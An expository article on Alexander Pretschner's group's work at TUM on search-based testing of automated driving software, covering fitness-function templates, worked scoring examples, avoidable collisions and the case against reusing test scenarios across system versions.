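# Alexander Pretschner's work on search-based testing and fitness functions for driving software

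## Testing driving software in simulated traffic, and what makes a test good

Alexander Pretschner is a professor of software engineering at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), and much of his research concerns testing. Between 2019 and 2023, he and a small group of co-authors studied how the car industry can choose, from countless possible traffic situations, the ones worth simulating to find faults in self-driving car software. In their method, a *fitness function*, a rule that scores how good each simulated test was, guides an optimizer in finding better tests. Software engineers call this *search-based testing*.

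Pretschner earned his doctorate at TUM and returned there as a full professor in 2012, after posts in Zurich, Kaiserslautern and Karlsruhe, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Alexander Pretschner*. He is scientific director of fortiss, Bavaria's research institute for software-intensive systems. He chaired the board of the Bavarian Research Institute for Digital Transformation (bidt) until 2026, according to bidt's *Prof. Dr. Alexander Pretschner*.

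Florian Hauer, then a doctoral student at TUM, and Bernd Holzmüller of the company ITK Engineering began the work on driving with a paper on optimizing test scenarios, which they presented at a German conference in 2018 (Hauer and Holzmüller, 2019, *Szenario-Optimierung für die Absicherung von automatisierten und autonomen Fahrsystemen*). Pretschner then joined them as an author of *Fitness Functions for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems* (Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller, 2019), which gave engineers templates for writing fitness functions. In the same year, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) asked whether a list of traffic situations is complete in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?* Papers on reusing old tests, avoidable collisions, intersections and drones followed, and Hauer finished his dissertation in 2021.

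TUM's list of papers on the subject from Pretschner's chair ends in 2023. He still publishes about testing, but the 2025 titles on the bibliography page *Alexander Pretschner* are on other topics, such as generating tests for neural networks and choosing regression tests for Rust programs. His most direct statement on driving software is therefore still a 2021 article, discussed below. Others at fortiss have continued the approach, and slides by Stocco (2026) present OpenSBT, an open framework for search-based testing of driving systems.

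### Why road tests are not enough

Fatal accidents are so rare that a manufacturer would have to test prototypes on the road over a very long distance to compare their fatal accident rate with that of human drivers. Hauer, Schmidt and Pretschner's group cite a calculation that puts the necessary distance at 6.61 billion kilometres, based on the average distance between two fatal accidents on German highways.

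The distance grows so large because a car can avoid fatal accidents by chance. If they happen at random, on average once every $s$ kilometres, the chance of driving $d$ kilometres without one is $e^{-d/s}$. When $s$ is the average for human drivers, a car that is no safer still has a 37% chance of driving $s$ kilometres without a fatal accident, and the chance drops below 5% only after about $3s$ kilometres. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would therefore nearly always fail a test that required it to drive that far without a fatal accident. To have a reasonable chance of passing, a manufacturer needs a car that is clearly safer than a human driver, and has to drive it much further while tolerating a few deaths.

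The distance count also starts again whenever the software changes. In *Re-Using Concrete Test Scenarios Generally Is a Bad Idea*, Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller (2020) point out that each version and variant of a system would need its own infeasible distance. Phil Koopman, who works on the safety of autonomous vehicles, made a similar point in a mailing-list post, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025). He wrote that every update may invalidate earlier experience, and that the human accident rate used for comparison is hard to determine. Hauer and Holzmüller still call road tests very important, but insufficient by themselves.

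Driving software is therefore tested in simulation, in a *closed loop*. The software controls a simulated car, the *ego vehicle*. It receives the state of the simulated traffic and selects an action, the simulator moves the ego vehicle accordingly, and the software receives the new traffic state. Each action can therefore change the traffic the software must respond to next. In an open loop, the software receives a recording, which stays the same even if the software brakes. The loop can contain a model of the system, the finished program or the actual hardware.

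Neurohr, Westhofen and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Considerations around Scenario-Based Testing for Automated Driving*, an analysis from the OFFIS institute in Oldenburg, note that a search in simulation can reveal only dangers that its parameters influence and that the simulator computes accurately. If the model omits wet asphalt, for example, the search cannot find a fault that depends on it.

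### From a type of situation to a single test

Pretschner's group describes traffic scenarios at three levels. A *scenario type* is a recurring kind of traffic situation, such as a lane change behind another car. A *parameterized scenario* adds the quantities that may vary and a range for each. A *concrete scenario* gives each quantity a single value, so a simulator can run it. Other authors call these levels functional, logical and concrete scenarios. *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (Ničković, 2026) still uses these terms, along with a further "abstract" level.

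The running example of the 2019 fitness-function paper is a highway scene with four cars. The ego vehicle accelerates from standstill and comes up behind a slower car. It moves to the middle lane, where it should slot in behind a second car, while a third car moves into the middle lane behind the ego vehicle at the same time. Throughout, the ego vehicle must keep its safety distances. Ten parameters describe what the other three cars do:

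| Parameter | Range | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Starting position of each other car | 0 to 300 m | 3 |
| Time at which each starts to accelerate | 0 to 3 s | 3 |
| Speed each tries to reach and hold | 80 to 140 km/h | 3 |
| Time at which the third car changes lane | 6 to 13 s | 1 |

Let $D_i$ be the range of the $i$-th parameter. The possible tests then form the ten-dimensional space $A = D_1 \times \dots \times D_{10}$. This space is infinite, and even a coarse grid over it is too large to run in full. Ten values per parameter give ten billion tests, which would take over 300 years at one test per second.

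Most of these tests would be useless anyway. In some, the ego vehicle never changes lane because nothing slow enough is in its way. In others, it moves in ahead of the second car instead of behind it, or the third car starts its manoeuvre several seconds late. Narrowing the ranges beforehand can't rule out such cases, because they depend on how the driving software behaves.

The ranges themselves are a matter of judgement. Hauer and Holzmüller suggest taking them from recorded driving data and from road standards, and keeping the number of parameters small so that the search stays manageable. They also warn against describing the scene so narrowly that possible situations drop out. Whatever falls outside the ranges goes untested, however good the search. (Whether the list of scenario types is itself complete is a separate problem.)

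### The search loop

The optimizer starts with a handful of concrete scenarios, which may come from an expert, earlier tests or a random draw. The simulator runs each one with the driving software in control. The fitness function then computes one number per test from the simulation results, such as the positions and speeds of the cars over time. In the group's papers, a lower number means a better test. The optimizer uses these numbers to pick new parameter values, and the cycle repeats.

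How the search picks the next scenarios depends on the algorithm. A genetic algorithm, the most familiar choice, keeps the better-scoring scenarios, mixes their parameter values and alters some of them at random. If a test with a late-starting car in the middle lane scored well, the next round will contain variations on it. Hauer and Holzmüller say that one usually cannot know in advance which algorithm will find the best test fastest. They recommend methods that get as much information as possible from each run when a single simulation is very slow. Methods that run many simulations at once make more sense when simulations are quick and computers are plentiful.

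The loop ends after a set number of rounds, when the computing time runs out, or when the optimizer stops finding better tests. Ideally, the test that remains is the *worst-case scenario*, the test in the space in which the system behaves worst. The argument is that if the system is safe in that test, it is safe everywhere in the space.

None of the stopping rules establishes that the search has found the worst case, though. Pretschner, Hauer and Schmidt themselves list this among the open problems in *Tests für automatisierte und autonome Fahrsysteme* (2021). The search also tacitly assumes, as Neurohr and colleagues explain, that a small change in the parameters causes a small change in the outcome, so that a fairly bad situation can lead the search to a worse one. Software that recognizes objects by machine learning can break this assumption, because a tiny change in the input may change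 its classification. Such a fault can be isolated in the search space, with no nearby results to guide the optimizer to it.

### When one test is better than another

So far, a "good" test has meant one that the fitness function rates highly. The 2021 article in the German computing journal *Informatik Spektrum* gives the reasoning behind the choice of fitness function, and that reasoning applies to far more than cars.

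Engineers test a system to show that it meets its specification and to find faults. For the first purpose, they usually divide the possible inputs into classes that the system should handle alike, such as all lane changes, and try a few from each. If the members of a class are alike as far as anyone knows, each is equally likely to expose a fault, so no test in the class is better than another and the engineer may as well choose at random. Pretschner and his co-authors conclude that anyone who calls one test better than another needs an assumption about where faults are likely to be.

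Hauer and colleagues had already gone further in their 2019 paper on scenario types. They wrote that without a hypothesis about defects, nobody can show that random picks from the entire input space are generally worse than picks from carefully defined classes. This calls into question whether defining the classes is worth the effort.

Pretschner and colleagues define a good test as one that finds potential faults cost-effectively, taking into account how severe and how likely a fault is and how much work the test takes. The definition refers to potential faults because requiring actual ones would lead to the absurd conclusion that a perfect system could have no good tests.

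Some researchers draw their tests in proportion to real traffic, because a cut-in at an ordinary distance happens every day and so seems to matter more than a freak event. Frequency would then be a reason to prefer some tests without any theory of faults. To account for this, the article classes risk-based testing, which weighs likelihood and severity, as a form of fault-based testing. I think this is only half satisfying, because the 2019 fitness functions score how close the ego vehicle comes to a violation and ignore how often the situation arises. A search that uses them can show how badly the software behaves at its worst, but it doesn't estimate how often that will happen on the road.

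### Testing at the limits

Pretschner's group adopts an old fault assumption from software testing, that programs tend to fail at the edges of their input ranges. Testers therefore try the largest and smallest integer, the empty list, or a divisor at or near zero. This is called *limit testing*, and it is practical because it reduces a vast range of inputs to a few values.

For driving software, the limit that matters is on the ego vehicle's behaviour. Setting every speed and position to its maximum would often produce an uneventful scene with the cars hundreds of metres apart. The group instead defines a *safe operating envelope*, the region, bounded by required safety distances and lane markings, that the ego vehicle must not leave. Any driving behaviour is allowed inside it. The tester needs to know only whether the car stayed inside, so this approach suits systems for which no specification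 prescribes the one correct manoeuvre, and it also works for machine-learned components.

A *good test case* is then one in which a correct system comes close to the limits of the envelope and a faulty system crosses them. Hauer and colleagues credit the idea to an earlier text by Pretschner on defect-based testing. To measure closeness, they use the *remaining buffer*, the actual distance to another car minus the required safety distance. A negative buffer is a violation. If the required distance is 25 metres, a gap of 30 metres leaves a buffer of 5 metres. At a speed that requires 40 metres, the buffer is −10 metres, although the raw distance is still 30.

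Testing at limits is usually justified by experience, but in this setting there is a stronger argument for it. The smallest buffer in the search space is negative if the system violates its safety distance anywhere in that space, and zero or more otherwise. An optimizer that found the minimum would therefore show whether the system ever violates that distance in the parameterized scenario, wherever the faults lie. The remaining uncertainty is whether the search found the minimum and whether the envelope and the simulation are right.

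A test is therefore good or bad only relative to a particular system, which is why the group objects to using recorded drives as a standard set of tests. Hauer and Holzmüller also noticed that a car can score well in every worst case by always keeping the largest possible distance, but such a car may never change lanes in dense traffic. So they propose a second search, for the largest gap in the next lane that the software still refuses to enter.

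### Earlier searches, and what changed with self-driving cars

Search-based testing of vehicles was about fifteen years old by then. Oliver Bühler and Joachim Wegener applied it to an automated parking system in 2003 and later to a braking assistant. Raja Ben Abdessalem and colleagues brought in machine learning in the 2010s. To speed up the search when testing an emergency braking system, they trained models that approximate the simulation. In other work they built decision trees to identify dangerous regions of the search space. They also searched for failures caused by interactions between adaptive cruise control and emergency braking. Hauer and colleagues praise these results but observe that the earlier researchers concentrated on the search algorithm and either took the fitness function as given or made one up for the case at hand.

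That is not very hard for a braking assistant, which reacts to an obstacle that the tester can place. Hauer and colleagues class such functions as levels 1 and 2 on the scale of the engineering association SAE International, where the system assists with steering, speed or both and the human remains the driver. At level 4, the system does all the driving within a limited domain and needs no human to take over. At level 5, it can drive wherever and whenever a human could. The group's standard example is a highway pilot, which counts as level 4 because it has to cope with everything that happens on the highway without handing control back.

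A highway pilot decides whether and when to change lane. A fitness function that rewards only small distances may therefore lead the optimizer to a scene in which the car follows another closely and never changes lane, so lane changing goes untested. The function must first reward the right manoeuvre at the right place and time, and only then small distances. A highway pilot also has many more scenario types than a parking aid, and each needs its own function. Hauer, Pretschner and Holzmüller argue that writing these functions is slow and takes experience, and that a badly made one leaves the good tests undiscovered. The tester may then see no failures and draw the wrong conclusion about the system. They do not report how often improvised functions have misled testers, so their case rests on reasoning, though the reasoning is plausible. They gave engineers templates for assembling fitness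 functions, so that engineers would not have to invent each one.

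## How a fitness function is built from templates

Hauer and colleagues divide the test goals a fitness function must reward into two kinds. A small remaining buffer is a *quantitative* goal. The intended situation, such as a lane change behind a particular car, is a *qualitative* goal because a test either contains it or doesn't.

An engineer could in theory drop the qualitative goals and search all highway situations at once, looking only for violations, but Hauer and colleagues expect current search algorithms to struggle with such a large search space. Testing one scenario type at a time also shows the engineer which situations the software handles badly, and the researchers expect certification authorities to demand such testing.

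### Measuring how close the car came to a violation

Template 1 takes the remaining buffer at every moment of the test and returns the smallest value:

$$f_1 = \min_t \big(d(t) - \mathit{safeDist}(t)\big)$$

Here $d(t)$ is the actual distance to another car at time $t$, and $\mathit{safeDist}(t)$ is the required distance. Because the required distance depends on the cars' speeds, a search for small raw distances can favour a safe test over an unsafe one. For example, in one test the ego vehicle drives slowly and comes within 20 metres of the car ahead, when the required distance is 15 metres. In another it drives fast and keeps 40 metres away, when the required distance is 50. By raw distance the first test looks more dangerous, although it is safe. Template 1 gives the first test a score of 5 and the second a score of −10, so the search moves towards the real violation.

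The sign of the score also shows whether the test failed, and its size shows by how many metres. Raw distance can't show either. In *OpenSBT*, the paper on the open testing framework, Sorokin, Munaro and colleagues (2023) used raw distance in their emergency-braking examples, together with the ego vehicle's speed at the closest moment. They then needed a separate rule, which counted a test as a failure if the distance reached zero while the car was still moving.

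Taking the minimum over time also matters, because an average can hide a brief dangerous moment. *SafePlanner* (2026) describes a testing tool that uses the average distance to the other vehicle during the test, along with the ego vehicle's position in its lane and its heading. If the ego vehicle keeps 100 metres away for nine seconds and then comes within 2 metres for one second, the average is about 90 metres, which looks safer than a steady 50. The other two terms may catch some of these cases, such as a swerve.

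### Putting the cars in the right place at the right time

The templates for qualitative goals return 0 if the situation has the intended form, and otherwise a penalty that shrinks as the test gets closer to that form. If the penalty were constant, all malformed tests would get the same score, and the optimizer would do no better than picking at random.

In the highway scene, the ego vehicle should move into the middle lane behind the second car. Let $s_e$ and $s_2$ be the positions of the two cars along the road at the moment the ego vehicle crosses the lane marking. The penalty is

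$$\beta = \begin{cases} s_e - s_2 & \text{if } s_e > s_2 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the ego vehicle is 40 metres ahead of the second car, the penalty is 40. A variation that puts it only 25 metres ahead scores better, and the search can continue from there until the ego vehicle is behind. The paper's general version of this template has its inequality reversed and would penalize exactly the correct tests, but the worked example has it right. A similar penalty, $\gamma$, applies if the third car is ahead of the ego vehicle when it crosses the lane marking itself.

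When the ego vehicle should move into a gap between two cars, Hauer and colleagues use its distance to the midpoint of the gap, so that the optimizer has one target instead of two edges.

The timing template works the same way, with seconds in place of metres. The ego vehicle and the third car should change lanes simultaneously, which here means that the third car starts at most one second before the ego vehicle and finishes no later than it does. If the timing is wrong, the penalty is the distance between two midpoints:

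$$\delta = \left| \frac{(t_{e,\text{start}} - 1) + t_{e,\text{end}}}{2} - \frac{t_{3,\text{start}} + t_{3,\text{end}}}{2} \right|$$

A lane change starts when the car crosses the marking and ends when it is fully in the new lane. Suppose the ego vehicle's lane change lasts from second 6 to second 8. The permitted window is then 5 to 8, and its midpoint is 6.5. If the third car changes lanes between seconds 12 and 14, the midpoint of that lane change is 13 and the penalty is 6.5. A third car that finishes half a second after the ego vehicle counts as late, so the condition is stricter than the usual meaning of "simultaneously".

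### Combining the conditions into one score

Most optimizers need a single number per test. Hauer and colleagues get it by nesting the templates. The function checks the conditions in a fixed order, and the first one that fails determines the score. Only a test that passes them all gets a score from template 1. To keep the levels apart, they add an *offset*, a large constant, to each penalty. They suggest powers of ten, which gives the following function for the highway scene:

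$$f = \begin{cases} \infty & \text{if the ego vehicle does not change lanes} \\ 100{,}000 + \beta & \text{if it changes lanes ahead of the second car} \\ 10{,}000 + \gamma & \text{if the third car changes lanes ahead of it} \\ 1{,}000 + \delta & \text{if the lane changes are not simultaneous} \\ \varepsilon & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The last value, $\varepsilon$, is the smallest remaining buffer to the second car during the ego vehicle's lane change. Six invented tests, from worst to best, would score like this:

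| What happens in the test | Score |
|---|---|
| The ego vehicle stays in its lane | ∞ |
| It changes lanes 40 m ahead of the car it should follow | 100,040 |
| It is placed correctly, but the third car is 12 m ahead of it | 10,012 |
| All cars are placed correctly, but the timing is off by 6.5 s | 1,006.5 |
| The situation is as intended, with a buffer of 5 m | 5 |
| The situation is as intended, and the ego vehicle is 3 m too close | −3 |

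Each offset has to be larger than any score the next level down can produce. Without offsets, a malformed test with the third car 12 metres ahead would score 12 and a correctly formed test with a buffer of 60 metres would score 60, so the optimizer would keep the malformed test over the useful one.

Powers of two can rank traffic rules by importance in a similar way. In an example from *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for driving software, a collision counts 8 and too little clearance on the right counts 1, so a drive that breaks both rules scores 9. With such weights, a violation worth 8 outweighs violations worth 4, 2 and 1 combined. But the sum records only which rules the car broke, so a near miss and an uneventful drive both score 0, which would give an optimizer little guidance. The nested function keeps the order of importance and also gives a malformed test a better score the closer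 it is to being useful.

The example function can also miss a crash. If the ego vehicle hits the slow car ahead before changing lanes, the test scores infinity, the worst possible value, because no lane change took place. The search would then discard the test. This is tolerable if another scenario type covers following a slow car, or if the engineer checks every simulation for collisions regardless of its score, but the function alone doesn't guarantee either.

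### Keeping the scores separate

Nesting discards some information. Two tests with the ego vehicle 40 metres ahead of the second car both score 100,040, even if the timing is perfect in one and far off in the other. The paper therefore includes a second version for *multi-objective* optimizers, which work with a list of scores instead of a single score.

For the highway scene, the list has five entries: the lane change, the ego vehicle's position, the third car's position, the timing and the buffer. Positions and timing count only once the ego vehicle changes lanes, and the buffer stays at infinity until the other entries are 0. The optimizer compares tests by the *Pareto* rule, under which one test is better than another if it is at least as good on every entry and better on at least one.

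A test whose only flaw is that the third car is 12 metres ahead of the ego vehicle scores (0, 0, 12, 0, ∞). Another, whose only flaw is that the ego vehicle is 40 metres ahead of the second car, scores (0, 40, 0, 0, ∞). Neither is better under the Pareto rule, so the optimizer can keep both and try to combine what is right about each. The nested function ranks the first higher because it scores 10,012 and the second scores 100,040. The two versions agree once a test has the intended form. A test with scores (0, 0, 0, 0, 5) beats every malformed test, and among well-formed tests only the buffer matters.

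### How well the templates have been tried out

Hauer and colleagues took their test cases from the largest study of everyday driving at the time, whose recordings include real collisions and near-collisions. Zhou and del Re had already sorted the highway cases into 24 scenario types. Hauer's team report that they could write a suitable fitness function for every type, and they publish the one for the most complex, the four-car scene. They argue from this that the templates are sufficient for most critical highway situations. The online supplement adds two search experiments on the same scene, with videos of the worst cases that single- and multi-objective search found.

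This is decent evidence that the templates are expressive enough, but much weaker evidence that they help. The paper reports no comparison with improvised fitness functions or random search, so it doesn't show how many more violations a template-based search finds. The people who invented the templates also wrote the 24 functions, but the templates were meant to save work for engineers who lack their experience.

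All 24 types take place on highways, where position along the road determines which car is ahead. At an intersection, the cars arrive from different roads, so "ahead" and "behind" may have no meaning until their paths meet. Kolb, Hauer and Pretschner (2021), in *Fitness Function Templates for Testing Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems*, transferred the templates to intersection scenarios such as left turns, demonstrated that engineers can use them there, and gave advice on pitfalls in applying the search.

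### Flat penalties and disputed distances

The highway function itself assigns a constant penalty, infinity, to any test without a lane change. Hauer and colleagues accept this because many tests in that space contain a lane change. The penalty would slow the search for a rarer situation. If one random test in a thousand had the intended form, the optimizer would need about a thousand simulations on average to get its first informative score.

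The group's later work on drones nevertheless used this shortcut. In the workshop slides *Testing UAVS*, Pretschner (2021) assigns a score of infinity to every drone flight that lacks the intended form, whether the drone should fly around an obstacle or through a gap. The engineer then doesn't have to design a graded penalty for each form of flight. Whether the search remains practical depends on how often a random flight has the right form.

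The required distance is harder to define. Template 1 leaves $\mathit{safeDist}$ open, and the engineer fills it in from a published model of safe driving. The choice of model affects both whether a test passes and where the search goes. Suppose the required distance is the ego vehicle's speed multiplied by a reaction time. In one test the vehicle drives at 30 metres per second with a gap of 50 metres, and in another at 20 metres per second with a gap of 35 metres. With a reaction time of one second, the buffers are 20 and 15 metres, so both tests pass and the slower one is more critical. With two seconds, the buffers are −10 and −5 metres, so both tests fail and the faster one is more critical.

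When nobody has specified a safety distance for a system, Pretschner's slides recommend minimizing the raw distance. The search can still look for the closest approach, but a person has to judge whether it was too close.

### Collisions that the car could not avoid

Hauer and colleagues treat a negative buffer as proof of faulty behaviour. This inference is fairly reliable in their highway scene, because the ego vehicle itself chooses to move in behind the second car. It is much less reliable when another car cuts in, because a car that swerves into the lane three metres ahead of the ego vehicle makes the buffer negative at once, whatever the software does. An optimizer that controls the other cars will produce such scenes because they score well.

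Hauer worked on this problem with another group, without Pretschner. In *Generating Avoidable Collision Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2020), Calò, Arcaini, Hauer and colleagues tested an industrial path planner, the component that chooses the car's path. The planner lists possible paths, scores them with a weighted formula and picks the one with the lowest score. They call a collision *avoidable* if the same planner, with different weights, would have avoided it in the same scenario, so no expert has to judge each crash.

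One way to find avoidable collisions is to search for a collision first and then for weights that prevent it. This sequential approach often failed because the first search found collisions so severe that no weights could prevent them. In *Search-Based Testing and Automatic Reconfiguration of a Path Planner*, Calò, Liu and colleagues (2020) therefore also searched for both at once. Each candidate consists of a scenario and a set of alternative weights. The search maximizes the difference in danger between the original and the altered planner, and keeps the change in weights small. It found more avoidable collisions than the sequential approach, which in some cases found none. However, the new weights often prevented only one collision, so a follow-up method looked for weights that prevent several.

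Tran, Riviere and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reference Benchmarks with Avoidability Criteria for Evaluating Autonomous Driving Systems*, object that a collision may come from a flaw in the planner's logic, or in perception or control, that no choice of weights can repair, so the definition would wrongly excuse it as unavoidable. The definition also applies only to planners of this design. Tran, Riviere and colleagues instead use a model of a careful human driver from the Japanese car industry. When another car cuts in, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. In those 1.15 seconds, a car at 30 metres per second travels about 35 metres. If the careful driver would have avoided the collision, the software should have too. The model driver only brakes, though, so some collisions it can't avoid may still be avoidable by steering.

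Unavoidable collisions can make up a large share of what a search finds. In *Teach-to-Crash*, Ghazal, Gaaloul and Maxim (2026) used a rule of thumb that counts a collision as avoidable if, at some point in the last two seconds, the ego vehicle had five metres of room to the side or enough distance to stop. For the simulator's built-in driver, 80% of the collisions their method found were avoidable under one speed setting, but only 40% under the other. They chose the rule's thresholds themselves and call it weak evidence. Even so, a tester who counted every collision in the second case could blame the software for many that it could not have prevented.

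### Newer ways to design the score

Weighted sums remain common. *SafePlanner* uses one, and so does PAFOT, an earlier tool that combines estimated time to collision, minimum distance, shortfall in safety distance and elapsed time. A good value on one term can make up for a bad value on another, so somebody has to tune the weights. Nesting avoids this problem for the form of the situation, because a higher danger score can't make up for a missing lane change.

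Ghazal and colleagues replaced PAFOT's genetic algorithm with language models. A small model proposes tests, and a larger one gives it new instructions when the collision rate and the time to collision stop improving. On average, 91% of the tests from this method ended in a collision, compared with 79% for PAFOT, although PAFOT found more collisions per simulated hour. An explicit fitness function may therefore matter less when a language model can change its strategy based on the results. But this search rewards any collision, so it doesn't solve the problem of testing a particular manoeuvre.

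Other researchers have changed what the score measures. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026) criticizes scoring tests by their closeness to a collision, because this concentrates the search on situations that are already nearly collisions. It proposes a two-stage search with traffic conflicts as the intermediate target. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) presents a tool for scenes with several self-driving cars. The tool keeps three separate scores and searches for many varied interactions between as few cars as possible. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) look for tests in which an updated system behaves differently from its predecessor, and penalize tests that stray far from conditions seen in operation. Template 1 has no such preference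 for realistic tests.

Hauer and colleagues hoped that software would one day derive fitness functions from a description of the scenario. Language models have made this practical. *AED* (2025) describes a system in which a language model, rather than human experts, writes the reward functions for training simulated cars to cause accidents. The system still needs a second, learned model to filter out accidents of the wrong type, whereas the position and timing templates do this with formulas.

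*Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest successor to the templates. A language model translates a description of the scenario into *signal temporal logic*, a notation for statements about quantities over time. A program then checks the result and turns it into a search objective and a pass/fail test. Signal temporal logic has a standard measure of how well a scene satisfies a statement. For "the distance always exceeds the required distance", the measure is the smallest difference between the two distances over time, which is the same as template 1 apart from a scaling factor.

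Zeng and colleagues also compared their method with a weighted objective tuned separately for each scenario type, a kind of comparison missing from the 2019 paper. Their method's rate of valid scenarios was 14 percentage points higher. Some manual work remains, since each type still needs its own fixed rule for choosing the attacking car and its own independent check of validity. The task also differs from the search that Hauer and colleagues describe, where the driving software runs in every simulation and its weaknesses therefore guide the search. Zeng and colleagues' method edits the attacking car's path, writes a model response for the ego vehicle and may adjust some bystanders, but leaves other traffic unchanged. The driving software under test runs only afterwards, in the finished scene.

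## What a search shows about one system

The templates help an engineer find the worst-case test for one system. In 2020, Hauer and colleagues asked whether such a test remains a good one when the system changes. If it does, engineers can collect tests once and run them on every new version instead of searching again each time.

### Three versions of one planner

The experiment used a simple lane change, in which the ego vehicle should move in behind one other car and keep its safety distance. Five parameters describe the scene. Each car drives at between 80 and 130 km/h. The other car starts up to 500 metres down the road and up to 5 seconds late, and the ego vehicle receives the command to change lanes up to 5 seconds after both cars have reached their speeds. The fitness function follows the templates, so a well-formed test's score is its smallest remaining buffer.

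The software under test was a lane-change planner from the research literature. It ran in CarMaker, a commercial simulator, with a physical model of a sports car. The planner predicts where the other car will be and keeps its own car a fixed *time gap* away. Version A uses the 0.5-second gap proposed by the planner's designers, which is 15 metres at 30 metres per second. Version B uses 1.2 seconds, or 36 metres at the same speed. Version C is B with slower speed control, so the car takes longer to brake as planned. An engineer might make this change for the passengers' comfort.

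A genetic algorithm ran 400 simulations for each version, in 20 rounds of 20 tests. Hauer and colleagues then ran the best test from each search on all three versions. The table gives the smallest remaining buffer in metres, with violations as negative numbers.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's test | −14.0 | 5.6 | −3.1 |
| B's test | 2.6 | 2.8 | −3.0 |
| C's test | 20.2 | 20.5 | −4.2 |

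In the test found by its own search, A violates its safety distance by 14.0 metres. It passes the tests from the other two searches, and in C's test it has 20 metres to spare. B never violates its safety distance, but its buffer is 5.6 metres in A's test and only 2.8 metres in the test from its own search, so A's test makes B look safer than it is.

C's fault, however, appears in all three tests, so reusing a test sometimes works. The table contains four cases in which a faulty version is run on a test from another version's search, and the test exposes the fault in two of them.

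Both misses come from running a later version's test on A, the oldest version. An engineer who built the three versions in order would have caught C's fault in a single simulation with either A's or B's test. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence against rerunning old tests on a new version than against using a shared catalogue, whose tests may come from a more cautious car than the one under test.

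A single counterexample refutes the idea that a good test stays good for every system. Hauer and colleagues conclude only that the quality of a reused test is unknown in general, and they don't estimate how often reuse fails. They also made reuse easier by leaving two other cars out of the scene, so that a reused test would at least still contain the right manoeuvre. They expect that if the ego vehicle had to move into a gap between two cars, different versions of the system would change lanes at different moments and miss the gap, but they didn't run that case.

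"Fault" also has a narrow meaning here. The fitness function takes its safety distance from a formal version of the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, while A's planner targets a half-second gap. A's violation is largely due to the difference between these two rules, and A might have passed if the fitness function had used a more lenient one.

### Recorded drives and test catalogues

Pretschner and colleagues wrote their 2021 article because carmakers, research consortia and certification bodies were discussing whether to replay recorded drives as tests. They argue that replaying drives is no better justified than random testing.

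Their example is a lane-change assistant that moves in too close behind another car. The engineers fix it by making the assistant more cautious, and then replay the same traffic. The assistant now stays in its lane, so the test no longer measures distances during a lane change. Even if the assistant did change lanes, the engineers wouldn't know whether this was still the situation in which it comes closest to the other car. Until they run the old test, they can't tell whether it is any better than one picked at random. As the article puts it, a good test for a VW Beetle is not automatically a good test for a Ferrari, and this holds whether the test came from a recording, an expert or an earlier search.

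Pretschner and colleagues see no reason to prefer the replayed test to any other in which the assistant stays in its lane. They accept that the test sounds plausible as a check, because the assistant should stay in its lane here. But no requirement singles out this exact situation, and in practice such assistants have no explicit specification at all.

A more popular idea is to collect a huge number of recordings and keep only the critical situations. Hauer and colleagues object that these situations were critical for the car that made the recording, or for its driver. Another car might have been further back at the decisive moment, or might never have tried to overtake.

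The comparison with random testing concerns what a tester can justify. Neither paper measures whether replayed drives or random tests find more faults, and replayed drives could well do better in practice. The argument also applies only to tests that the system passes. If a reused test ends in a violation, the system has a fault, wherever the test came from. It therefore makes sense to run the old tests first, which takes one simulation each, and to use them as starting points for a new search.

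### Objections to giving up reuse

Software engineers rerun old tests after every change, a practice called *regression testing*. According to Pretschner and colleagues, these tests cover functions that the change was supposed to leave alone. When a function changes, its tests have to change too. Hauer and colleagues make a corresponding exception to the ban on reusing tests for driving software. Engineers may reuse tests if they know that a change has left the driving behaviour as it was, but they have to make that case themselves.

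Version C shows how hard that can be. It has the same planner as B and differs only in a speed-control setting. With that change, the worst buffer fell from 2.8 metres to −4.2 metres, though an engineer could easily have judged that lane changes would be unaffected.

A common catalogue is also attractive because every manufacturer faces the same tests. Hauer and colleagues suggested in 2019 comparing systems instead by how each performs in its own worst case. The table supports their suggestion. An authority that used only B's test would pass A and B and fail C, as would one that used only C's test. But A's worst violation is more than three times as large as C's. Comparing worst cases puts B first, C second and A last.

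This kind of comparison depends on how thoroughly each system was searched. A manufacturer that stops after 50 simulations will probably report a less severe worst case than one that runs 5,000. The comparison is fair only if an independent body runs the searches, or at least sets the method and the number of simulations.

In this experiment, a new search took 400 simulations per version, while reusing a test takes one. Hauer and colleagues argue that the extra simulations are unavoidable unless someone can show that the old tests are safe to reuse. They recommend keeping the parameterized scenarios and generating new concrete ones for each system. Engineers can then reuse the parameters, ranges and fitness function, and only the computation has to be repeated. Recordings remain useful as a source of scenario types.

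### When the search finds no violation

B's search ended with a buffer of 2.8 metres. This proves B safe only if the search found the worst case, which a heuristic search can't guarantee. The 2020 paper calls B safe with respect to the search space in one place and "seemingly safe" in another, and only the second description is accurate.

The 400 simulations are few for a space of this size. Testing every combination of ten values for each of the five parameters would take 100,000 runs, and neighbouring starting positions of the other car would still be 56 metres apart. A violation that occurs only within a 20-metre stretch could fall between two of these positions.

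Random testing would at least allow a statistical bound on the share of the space that leads to violations. If that share is $p$, the chance that 400 independent random tests all pass is $(1-p)^{400}$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about 0.75%. If all 400 tests passed, an engineer could therefore say with 95% confidence that less than about 0.75% of the space leads to violations.

The same calculation doesn't work for a genetic algorithm, because it makes later tests resemble earlier ones that scored well. It may spend most of its 400 simulations around one harmless near miss while the real fault lies elsewhere. Only the first round of 20 tests, if the algorithm draws them at random, is an independent sample, and 20 clean tests only limit the failing share to about 14%. An engineer who wants both a search and a bound can run 400 random tests as well, which doubles the number of simulations.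 Even then, the bound describes a share of the parameter space, and situations that fill 0.5% of that space may be very common on the road.

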